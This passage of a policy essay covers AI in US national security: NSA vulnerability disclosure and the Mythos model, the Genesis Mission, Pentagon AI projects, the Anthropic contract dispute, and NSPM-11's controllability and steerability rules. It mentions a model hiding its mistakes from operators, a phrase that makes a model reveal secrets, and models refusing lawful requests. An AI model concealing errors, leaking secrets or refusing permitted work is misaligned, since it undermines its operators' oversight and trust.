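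Microsoft had issued a fix that March, reportedly after the NSA warned the company about the theft. But many people had not installed the fix by May, when the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to lock more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

Earlier disclosure would have given computer owners years to install the fix, though some would still not have installed it. The RAND rate also understates the danger of a stockpile like the NSA's, because it covers only flaws that outsiders discover independently and leaves out theft, which can expose a whole collection at once. Theft of an AI model could be worse, since the thief could use it to find new flaws after companies had fixed the old ones.

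### Splitting the agency or merging it

A review group that Obama appointed after Snowden's leaks recommended in December 2013 that the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, become a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group worried that the NSA's offensive and defensive missions could conflict and that combining them damaged trust in the defenders. It also wanted the White House to oversee decisions about zero-days and allow their use only rarely and briefly. The administration strengthened the White House's role but kept the defensive arm inside the NSA.

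The NSA then did the opposite of what the group had recommended. In February 2016 its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, announced that it would merge the defensive and signals intelligence directorates into one operations directorate. His successor, General Paul Nakasone, partly reversed this in October 2019 by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave the defensive mission its own leader again but kept it inside the NSA. In January 2020 the agency publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw. Daniel had said in 2014 that the government disclosed most flaws without taking credit.

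Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, with its own chief executive and a public role advising companies and citizens. GCHQ also keeps some zero-days for offensive use, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*. But under the equities process that GCHQ published in 2018, the board that decides whether to disclose or keep a flaw is usually chaired by an NCSC official, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee above it. This gives the people who protect British networks a stronger position than their American counterparts.

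Germany and France went further and gave the job of protecting networks to agencies outside their foreign intelligence services. Germany created its agency in 1991 and France in 2009. Both governments also employ hackers, so they still have to decide what to do with the software flaws they find. But the defenders do not report to an intelligence chief, so they can take a disagreement to their own superiors.

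Agencies that do both attack and defense argue that each improves the other. Analysts who watch foreign hackers learn whom the hackers plan to attack and how, and can warn the targets. The NCSC, for example, reported a flaw to Microsoft in 2019 that could have allowed another worm like WannaCry. Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some flaws secret when he was White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017. He argued that exploiting them produces intelligence about criminals and foreign hackers, and that disclosing every flaw would amount to unilateral disarmament.

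Those are good reasons for attackers and defenders to share what they know, but weaker ones for putting both under one director, since separate agencies can also share intelligence. The more practical objection to separation is that few people have these skills, and two agencies would compete to hire them. AI could ease that shortage, because both agencies can run copies of the same model.

### Mythos at the NSA

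Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company restricts because they are so good at finding software flaws, gave the NSA a powerful tool for both attack and defense in 2026. In a test of secure government systems that Anthropic worked on with US intelligence agencies, the model found flaws within hours. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". An unnamed official cautioned that finding the flaws that quickly did not mean the model could have exploited them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

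By then the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products in a dispute over limits on their military use. The NSA still had access, but parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The same month, Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relayed a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

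*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted in August, gives the fullest account of how the NSA kept the model. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether the model could help it break into well-protected foreign networks, including those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Officials allowed this use on an "experimental" basis. A recently departed official said that shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament", the phrase Joyce had used about zero-days nine years earlier.

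The officials' defensive argument was reasonable, since the test had found flaws in some of the government's most sensitive systems. But the access also served the NSA's offensive work. In a program that depended on such an exemption, a defensive justification could remain true while most of the work moved to offense. Congress could check by asking the agency how much of the model's computing time each mission used, and how many of the flaws the model found in commercial software had been reported to the manufacturers.

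### Flaws by the thousand

AI has greatly increased the number of known system flaws. Cybersecurity experts warn that models from Anthropic and OpenAI find flaws faster than defenders can fix them (Miller, 2026, *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*).

After someone reports a flaw, the software's maintainers have to write a fix and users have to install it. SecurityWeek cites Verizon's finding that organizations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 a year earlier, and fully patched only 26% of such flaws.

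The equities process was built for much smaller numbers of flaws. In fiscal 2023 it produced 39 disclosures. Suppose the NSA used AI to find 5,000 flaws a year. The secretariat would send out 20 each business day, and with five days to reply, the other agencies would have about 100 under review at once. If they disagreed about only 5% of the flaws, the board would have to vote on 250 a year, or about 21 at each monthly meeting. At that volume, officials could not examine each flaw as closely as the charter's criteria require.

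Automatically disclosing most flaws would reduce the board's load. Agencies could report every flaw unless one of them asked within a few days to keep it, and the board would consider only those requests. This would fit the charter's preference for disclosure, but an agency could still overwhelm the board with requests. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) also conclude that the government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI is finding so many.

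The yearly review may also be too slow. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will shorten its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). US experts told The New York Times that China was perhaps six months or less behind in AI models. If a Chinese model could find the same flaws six months later, Chinese hackers might know about a flaw for half a year before the board reviewed it again.

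How often two agencies would find the same flaws depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose a product has 10,000 flaws, and the American and Chinese agencies each find a random 1,000. They would share about 1,000 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 100, so China would know 10% of the NSA's collection. If the product had only 1,500 flaws, they would share about 667, or 67%. Keeping a flaw secret is more dangerous in the second case, and fixing one does more good because it removes a larger share of what attackers can find. Similar AI models would probably find similar flaws, so the real overlap could be higher than either figure.

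Disclosure figures have also become less informative. When manufacturers fixed most reported flaws, a high disclosure rate meant the government was giving up most of its opportunities to attack. If reports arrive faster than manufacturers can fix the flaws, the NSA could disclose a flaw and still exploit it for months before a fix reached its targets. The number of flaws patched would be a better measure, but the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

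The government has started Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Experts think its promises are overblown, but that it could help organizations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). A paper described in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for a larger effort to coordinate governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency responders, partly because China is also developing AI that finds vulnerabilities.

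AI companies have also begun to find weaknesses in encryption, which can affect many products at once. On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. They saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not name the affected methods. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST said very little, while the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, became the most useful source of technical information. Four days later, VandeHei (2026) compared the NSA's response to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

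It is unclear whether the equities process applies to these discoveries, because it covers flaws that come from government agencies, their contractors and foreign partners, and AI companies found these on their own. Keeping the details secret makes sense while organizations replace vulnerable encryption, since publishing them would help attackers. But the NSA also collects encrypted foreign communications, and until other countries replace the same encryption methods, it may be able to use what the companies reported.

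## The Genesis Mission and current military AI programs

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI program. It turned a year old in November 2026, so its early plans can be compared with what it has done since. The Pentagon's own AI programs, which were military from the start, have far larger budget requests and create demand for Genesis's computers and scientists.

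### The November 2025 order

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an "American Science and Security Platform" that joins government supercomputers, cloud computing, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) to test hypotheses and run experiments. The stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which is narrower than building AGI.

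The Energy Secretary runs the Genesis Mission, and the President's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the daily work. The executive order gives the armed forces no special say over the budget, goals or access rules, so Genesis is not a defense-led program.

The order names six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. All six are dual-use, but none is a weapons field. National security was still part of the mission from the first day. The order lists it among the expected benefits and includes national security sites in the mission's resources. The department's statement that day, in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), set three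 goals, in energy, basic science and national security. The third included the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile and faster development of "defense-ready materials".

### What the mission has funded

The first money came within weeks. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported $320 million in awards in December 2025, largely to national laboratories. The Department of Energy then invited applications for another $293 million. In July 2026 it chose 278 projects, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them (60%), national laboratories 87 (31%), companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

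In October the Department of Energy added 18 projects and gave a first-year total of 297, one more than its two announcements add up to. Twelve of the new awards are larger, second-phase grants totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes work on fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth extraction, enzymes, particle accelerators and quantum computing. One project would design microchips that survive in space and under high radiation, which could be used in both satellites and missiles.

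The Genesis Mission also gave civilian work to two weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects on subjects that include fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, as Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*.

These awards are overwhelmingly civilian, but they are a poor measure of Genesis's weapons work because the nuclear weapons laboratories can use the mission's tools without winning a grant. In May, two months before the department chose the first of the 297 projects, the laboratories flew a test vehicle designed with those tools.

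GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) puts the total research investment at roughly $5 billion across more than 15 agencies, without separating weapons from civilian science. The order requires a yearly report to the President on the platform's status, users, results and partnerships, but not on how the money is divided between the two. The weapons and civilian shares of the budget are therefore missing for the program where they would be most useful.

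Some critics worry about a different shift, from ordinary research to AI. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Tech Policy Press that the mission should not substitute for the work of other research agencies (*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). If Genesis did displace other physics, that would hurt physicists, but it would be drift toward weapons only if the new work were military.

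### Aires Tide

The Aires Tide test vehicle measures the conditions a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. Scientists from the weapons laboratories designed it with AI and two of the government's fastest supercomputers, and made it partly by 3D printing. In May 2026 they dropped it from 32,000 feet in two tests over an Army range in Utah.

NNSA (2026), which manages the nuclear stockpile, called Aires Tide "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". It said the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but gave no dollar figures. The savings may not carry over to warheads, which must meet much stricter engineering requirements.

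The agency's administrator, Brandon Williams, wants to apply the method to warheads. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) writes that Genesis will improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production. He also wants "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those the government already plans to build. He argues that if the United States can produce tailored weapons quickly, rivals will see little point in introducing new ones. It is at least as plausible that a rival would fear falling behind and use AI in the same way. Williams distinguishes a "capabilities race" from an arms race, but a foreign planner would have trouble telling them apart.

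Williams stresses that only the President can decide to use a nuclear weapon, and that AI supports human experts without replacing them. He also describes how the laboratories licensed a commercial frontier model, with its safeguards specially configured for national security work, and ran it on classified computers with no outside connection. They did not need to train a separate weapons model.

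A weapons vehicle may have come first because the weapons laboratories already had the supercomputers and decades of classified data, and because a flight test gives a quick, clear result.

### Drift or original design

The Department of Energy's lists of "challenges", the problems that Genesis is meant to solve, are the best evidence of the program's requirements. The first, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, appeared in February 2026. A longer list followed that summer, after other agencies had joined. The categories below sort the challenges roughly by subject.

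| | February 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Designing, making or maintaining weapons** | 5 (19%) | 3 (9%) |
| **Detecting, tracing or preventing nuclear threats** | 3 (12%) | 3 (9%) |
| **Other security topics** | 0 | 3 (9%) |
| **Everything else** | 18 (69%) | 24 (73%) |
| **Total** | 26 | 33 |

The weapons share fell by half, partly because the department seems to have merged several nuclear challenges into one. The civilian list also gained four health challenges, including childhood cancer and drug discovery. One of the "other security topics" is mostly about NASA's spacecraft and a Moon base.

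The weapons challenges are now fewer but broader. Those on the February list dealt only with nuclear weapons. The new list, in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, includes a joint challenge with the Pentagon to use AI to design "conventional and nuclear weapon components and full systems" and to cut development from years to months. The armed forces now help write the requirements, which they did not do when the mission started.

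Forty-six days after Trump's order, the Pentagon announced that it would "support and leverage" the Genesis platform so that its forces and weapons developers would benefit from the computing power. The order reserves no computing time for civilian research, so military work could displace it if computing time runs short.

Aires Tide is therefore part of the original design, not drift. The department named the nuclear stockpile as a goal on the first day and already spends more on nuclear defense than on anything else. The case for drift rests on the addition of conventional weapons and the Pentagon joining as a partner. Both changes are less than a year old, too recent to count as lasting, and the health projects are a change in the other direction.

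Drift is harder to judge when a program's purpose is vague. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the think tank IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26, and calls for measurable goals. Such goals would help outsiders detect drift, though they could also favor the work that is easiest to test.

### The Pentagon's seven projects

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out its own plans in a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. The memo orders the military to become an "AI-first" force and starts seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). Each project has one accountable leader, reports progress monthly and had six months to give its first demonstration.

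| Project | Stated aim |
|---|---|
| **Swarm Forge** | Combat units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| **Agent Network** | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| **Ender's Foundry** | Faster simulations of war against opponents that use AI |
| **Open Arsenal** | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
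| **Project Grant** | Replace fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
| **GenAI.mil** | Give commercial AI models to all three million staff |
| **Enterprise Agents** | Use AI agents for administrative work |

Two of the seven projects are office tools that any large employer might want. Open Arsenal is the most ambitious, because intelligence about an enemy's equipment normally takes years to influence the design of a weapon. Its goal of doing this in hours is realistic for a software change, such as training a drone to recognize a new vehicle, but hardly for a new missile. Project Grant is an attempt to make deterrence measurable.

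The memo creates the kind of incentives that cause problems in the two-task model. Offices must report how fast they deploy AI and how much they use it, and their future funding will largely depend on those figures. Budget officials will review exercises that make no serious use of AI. The memo sets no comparable measure for safety and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also tells officials to weigh "equities" as if the country were at war. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

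One argument for this haste is that Pentagon software has often arrived years late, and a slow rollout leaves soldiers with worse tools than their opponents. The memo also sets a new standard for contracts with AI companies, and that standard has caused more conflict than the seven projects.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a combatant command for drones, robots and AI. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, usually under a four-star officer. The new command would be the 12th, and the Pentagon wants to open it by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress first (Weeks, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). It is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the services. The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom'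 to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes it as part of a move from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones.

The plan grew quickly. In April Hegseth had told Congress to expect only a "sub-unified command", a smaller headquarters inside an existing one. The Pentagon also requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal 2027, up from about $226 million before, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. That is about 240 times as much, and more than the Energy Department requested for all its work in fiscal 2025. In July a Pentagon memo put the group under a single manager for unmanned systems.

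Such a large request could protect Genesis from drift, since generals who can buy their own AI have less reason to take over a science program. It could also draw people and chips away from Genesis, as the two-task model would predict.

### Maven and battlefield use

Project Maven, the best-known military AI system, is much older than the new command. The Pentagon began it in 2017 to find objects in drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The software company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and suggests targets to officers. Maven served military operations from the start, so its growth from sorting video to suggesting targets expanded its military purpose rather than replacing a civilian one.

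In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not say whether this was true, and the model's role remains unconfirmed. In March The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested and ranked targets in the US air campaign against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said publicly that they were using AI to sort through large amounts of data and that people made the final decisions about what to strike, but he did not name the systems.

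It is much less clear how carefully people reviewed the suggestions. If a system proposed 1,000 targets a day and 20 officers each spent 10 hours checking them, each target would get 12 minutes. With five officers, each target would get three minutes, and a commander could still truthfully say that a person had decided. Public accounts do not establish how long officers took, how many suggestions they rejected, or whether software errors led to civilian deaths.

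Software can shape a strike even when a person launches the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military's definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that hits them. It cites Ukraine and Russia, where such software is already in use. Under that definition, rules for autonomous weapons could also apply to general-purpose AI models that companies sell.

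## What the US military asks of AI companies

The Pentagon has no AGI program, but it has written down what it expects from companies that build frontier models. Hegseth's memo of January 9, 2026, and a presidential memorandum of June 5 are the best public evidence of what a defense sponsor would require of an AGI. Both cover finished models that the government buys, so a sponsor that paid for training could ask for more.

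### The January memo

Hegseth's memo, which also started the seven pace-setting projects, told Department of War officials to put new models into military use within 30 days of their public release. It made this speed "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

Frontier models go out of date quickly. If the military had spent six months testing Fable 5 after its June release, it would have been two versions behind when it finished. But 30 days is a short time to test a model, especially if engineers also have to install it on classified networks in that time.

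Hegseth openly accepted this danger when he judged moving too slowly to be worse than "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is roughly how well a model does what people intend. No current model is perfectly aligned, so a military that required perfect alignment could not use any of them. But he set no limit on how much misalignment is acceptable, so officials would get the same guidance about a model that sometimes misreads a request and one that sometimes hides its mistakes from its operators.

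Companies usually publish usage policies, which list things customers may not do with their models. Hegseth told the department to use models without such limits on lawful military uses. He gave its acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause bars suppliers from setting their own limits on lawful military uses.

The clause's scope depends on what the law forbids. It would not let officers use a model to plan attacks on civilians, because the laws of war prohibit such attacks. But no US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's policy on them is a directive that its leaders can rewrite. Federal agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and online habits from data brokers, often without a warrant. An AI model could combine those records into profiles of millions of people, and much of this might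 be legal.

Hegseth also barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and gave the department's AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity. A good test of truthfulness would help civilian users too. But the memo doesn't define "ideological", so the results would depend heavily on who writes the test. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 lawful requests and the graders count refusals as bias. A model that declined 40 would score at most 96%, and its developer would have a commercial reason to train the refusals away even if no contract mentioned them.

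### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, gives the sequence of events.

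On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until February 27 to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on February 26. In a public statement, Amodei said that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. He also said that officials had contradicted themselves by threatening both to label Anthropic a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits, which would treat Claude as essential to national security.

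On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

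The administration ended a contract and also restricted what other organizations could do with Anthropic. Suppose an AI company sells $200 million a year to the Pentagon and $2 billion to military contractors, which use a tenth of what they buy on their Pentagon work.

| Government action | Sales lost in this example | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying | $200 million | Allowed |
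| Contractors also stop using the model for Pentagon work | $400 million | Upheld in September 2026 |
| Contractors stop all business with the company | $2.2 billion | Struck down in August 2026 |

A company that could easily survive losing the Pentagon as a customer might still give in to the threat in the last row. The Air Force had influence over the Shuttle because NASA needed its support, whereas Anthropic mainly needed the government to leave its other customers alone.

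### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. A federal judge temporarily blocked one designation, along with the administration's order that other agencies stop using Claude, according to Hoodline's *Trump fast tracks military AI, vows it will not trample rights* (2026).

Anthropic's position improved over the summer, first with Fable 5's return to the market in July. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the supply chain risk designation before her. She called it "illegal and baseless" and found it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order permanently blocks the campaign against Anthropic's other business. The Pentagon can still stop using Claude and pick another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop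 buying Claude*). The government said it would appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

Four weeks later, on September 25, Anthropic lost the other case when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented the kind of risk covered by a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Both decisions can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about how dangerous Claude was.

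On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports its argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. The court had not decided the petition when he wrote on November 20.

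For now Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies and to defense contractors for their non-Pentagon business, but it is shut out of most Pentagon work. Replacing Claude took longer than the planned 180 days, which ended on September 2. On September 11 officials still expected to finish moving classified work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The NSA still had its exemption for Mythos in August.

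### The June memorandum

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extended several of the Pentagon's terms to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaced the Biden administration's policy and requires every AI system these agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability is the ability to shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". A hospital would want both abilities, as the military does. Officers can control a drone if they can watch it and call it back, and they can steer the model inside it if their engineers can change what it tries to do.

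The definition of steerability does not specify whose objectives count. Other passages narrow this by requiring AI systems to operate in accordance with the law and by defining the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Trump therefore asked neither for models that would carry out unlawful orders nor for models that would refuse them, and left responsibility for legality with commanders and agency heads.

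Agencies must also make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A supplier's promise never to use an off switch would not be enough, because the supplier must not be able to turn the system off at all. The basic idea seems reasonable, since an army would not want tanks that the manufacturer could stop remotely.

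Safety fixes are a harder case. If a company discovered that a certain phrase made its model reveal secrets, it would need permission before repairing the military's copy. The text doesn't settle whether the ban also reaches refusals that a company trains into a model. A model that declines a lawful request is unusable for that request, but the company can't switch those refusals on or off after delivery, so it may not count as "preventing" anything.

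As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies, including subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year and must report it to two presidential aides within 30 days. A waiver could cover the NSA's use of Mythos, for example.

Two shorter provisions of the memorandum matter for a future AGI program. The first lets agencies develop AI internally when commercial products do not meet their security or mission needs. This is probably the closest current US policy comes to permitting a defense-led program, though the memorandum does not mention AGI or provide money for it. The second requires the Energy Secretary to use the Genesis Mission to apply AI to national security missions.

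EPIC, a privacy organization, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but both were already illegal or open to challenge in court. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" with earlier policy, and approved of the emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, written by two experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a mixed assessment and recommends what Congress should do next.

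### Who should set the limits

The government's case is about accountability. Trump's memorandum traces public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with elections, and voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. Commanders also need to know before a battle what a system will do, and a supplier's limits may be vague in combat. For example, some warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. If a missile came from a crewed aircraft that was also within range, it may be unclear whether the gun's software would count as lethal autonomous warfare. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means is a critical gap.

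Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He thought a supplier could still decline to sell a product for uses the product was not reliable enough for, and for a few uses that would damage democracy. The government could then buy from someone else, so the supplier would not be controlling military decisions.

The case for overriding an AI company's usage policy is stronger when the military has few other suppliers. One company's refusal affects the military little if several others sell comparable models, but if only one has a model good enough for the job, its usage policy could work like a national rule that nobody voted for. Even then, Congress would have a better claim than a defense secretary to write the rule, and Congress had not decided either of the questions that Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about.

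A state AGI program would have no outside supplier that could refuse the military's demands. The dispute became public because Anthropic, a company with its own money and lawyers, objected. If Anthropic's researchers had been government employees, Hegseth could have changed the usage rules with an internal memo, and the public might never have heard of the two limits.

### The weapons-autonomy directive

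Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the version in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on January 25, 2023. That version does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must also review some kinds of weapon before the services develop or field them.

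No new version of the directive had become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or kept the update private. It has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned in June whether 90 days was enough. He asked how a new directive would keep autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops by mistake. He also warned that enemies could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents, which might lead allies to restrict US access to their bases and airspace.

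Congressional auditors reported in October that the Pentagon was building weapons and other AI projects that officials said did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects they surveyed included software for recognizing targets.

The Pentagon has moved faster on the organization that will use these weapons. A November 30 memo sets a January 7, 2027, deadline for sending Trump a choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command. The memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

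The directive's weak legal status has mattered more since the January memo. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its own limits and relies on the government's. If the main limit on autonomous weapons is department policy, officials can loosen it after the supplier has signed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its defense bill this year, which would be harder to change than department policy if enacted.

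### Companies that relaxed their own rules

AI companies started moving toward military work before Hegseth wrote his memo. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said it was already working on cybersecurity with the Pentagon's research agency, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

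In 2018, after protests over Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and a colleague justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together, including on national security. Anthropic also relaxed its terms, but to a lesser extent.

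In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight technology companies, not including Anthropic, to use their AI on its classified networks. The agreements gave the military replacements for Claude and less reason to compromise with Anthropic.

The changes at OpenAI and Google came before the "any lawful use" clause, so they cannot be responses to it. Competition for contracts, fear of China and a change of mood in the industry are all plausible causes. Companies can thus move toward military work without a defense agency in charge, which weakens the argument that defense leadership causes drift. However, a company can also refuse, as Google did when it left Maven in 2018 and Anthropic did in 2026, when it went to court. Staff of a defense-led program could resign, but the program would keep the model.

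Whether these companies have drifted depends on which of the four signs one looks at. Their rules on access have changed, and OpenAI's change has lasted nearly three years. Their budgets have changed much less, because most of their revenue still comes from civilians. The sign to watch is what they train models to do. Vincent's September report described early use of "military-tuned" frontier models, but this need not affect the versions civilians use if companies tune separate copies. A company changing its shared model to do better on the Pentagon's benchmarks would be much stronger evidence of drift.

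## Obedience to command as an alignment target, and its alternatives

US policy requires national security agencies to be able to steer their AI systems, but it does not specify how a system should respond to an illegal order. The people who train the system have to decide that, including which orders, if any, it should refuse.

### Four alignment targets

Obedience to command means that a system does what authorized superiors order. It checks who gave the order, but not whether the order is right. It can still tell a commander facts he may have missed, because they might change what he wants, but if he repeats the order, the system obeys.

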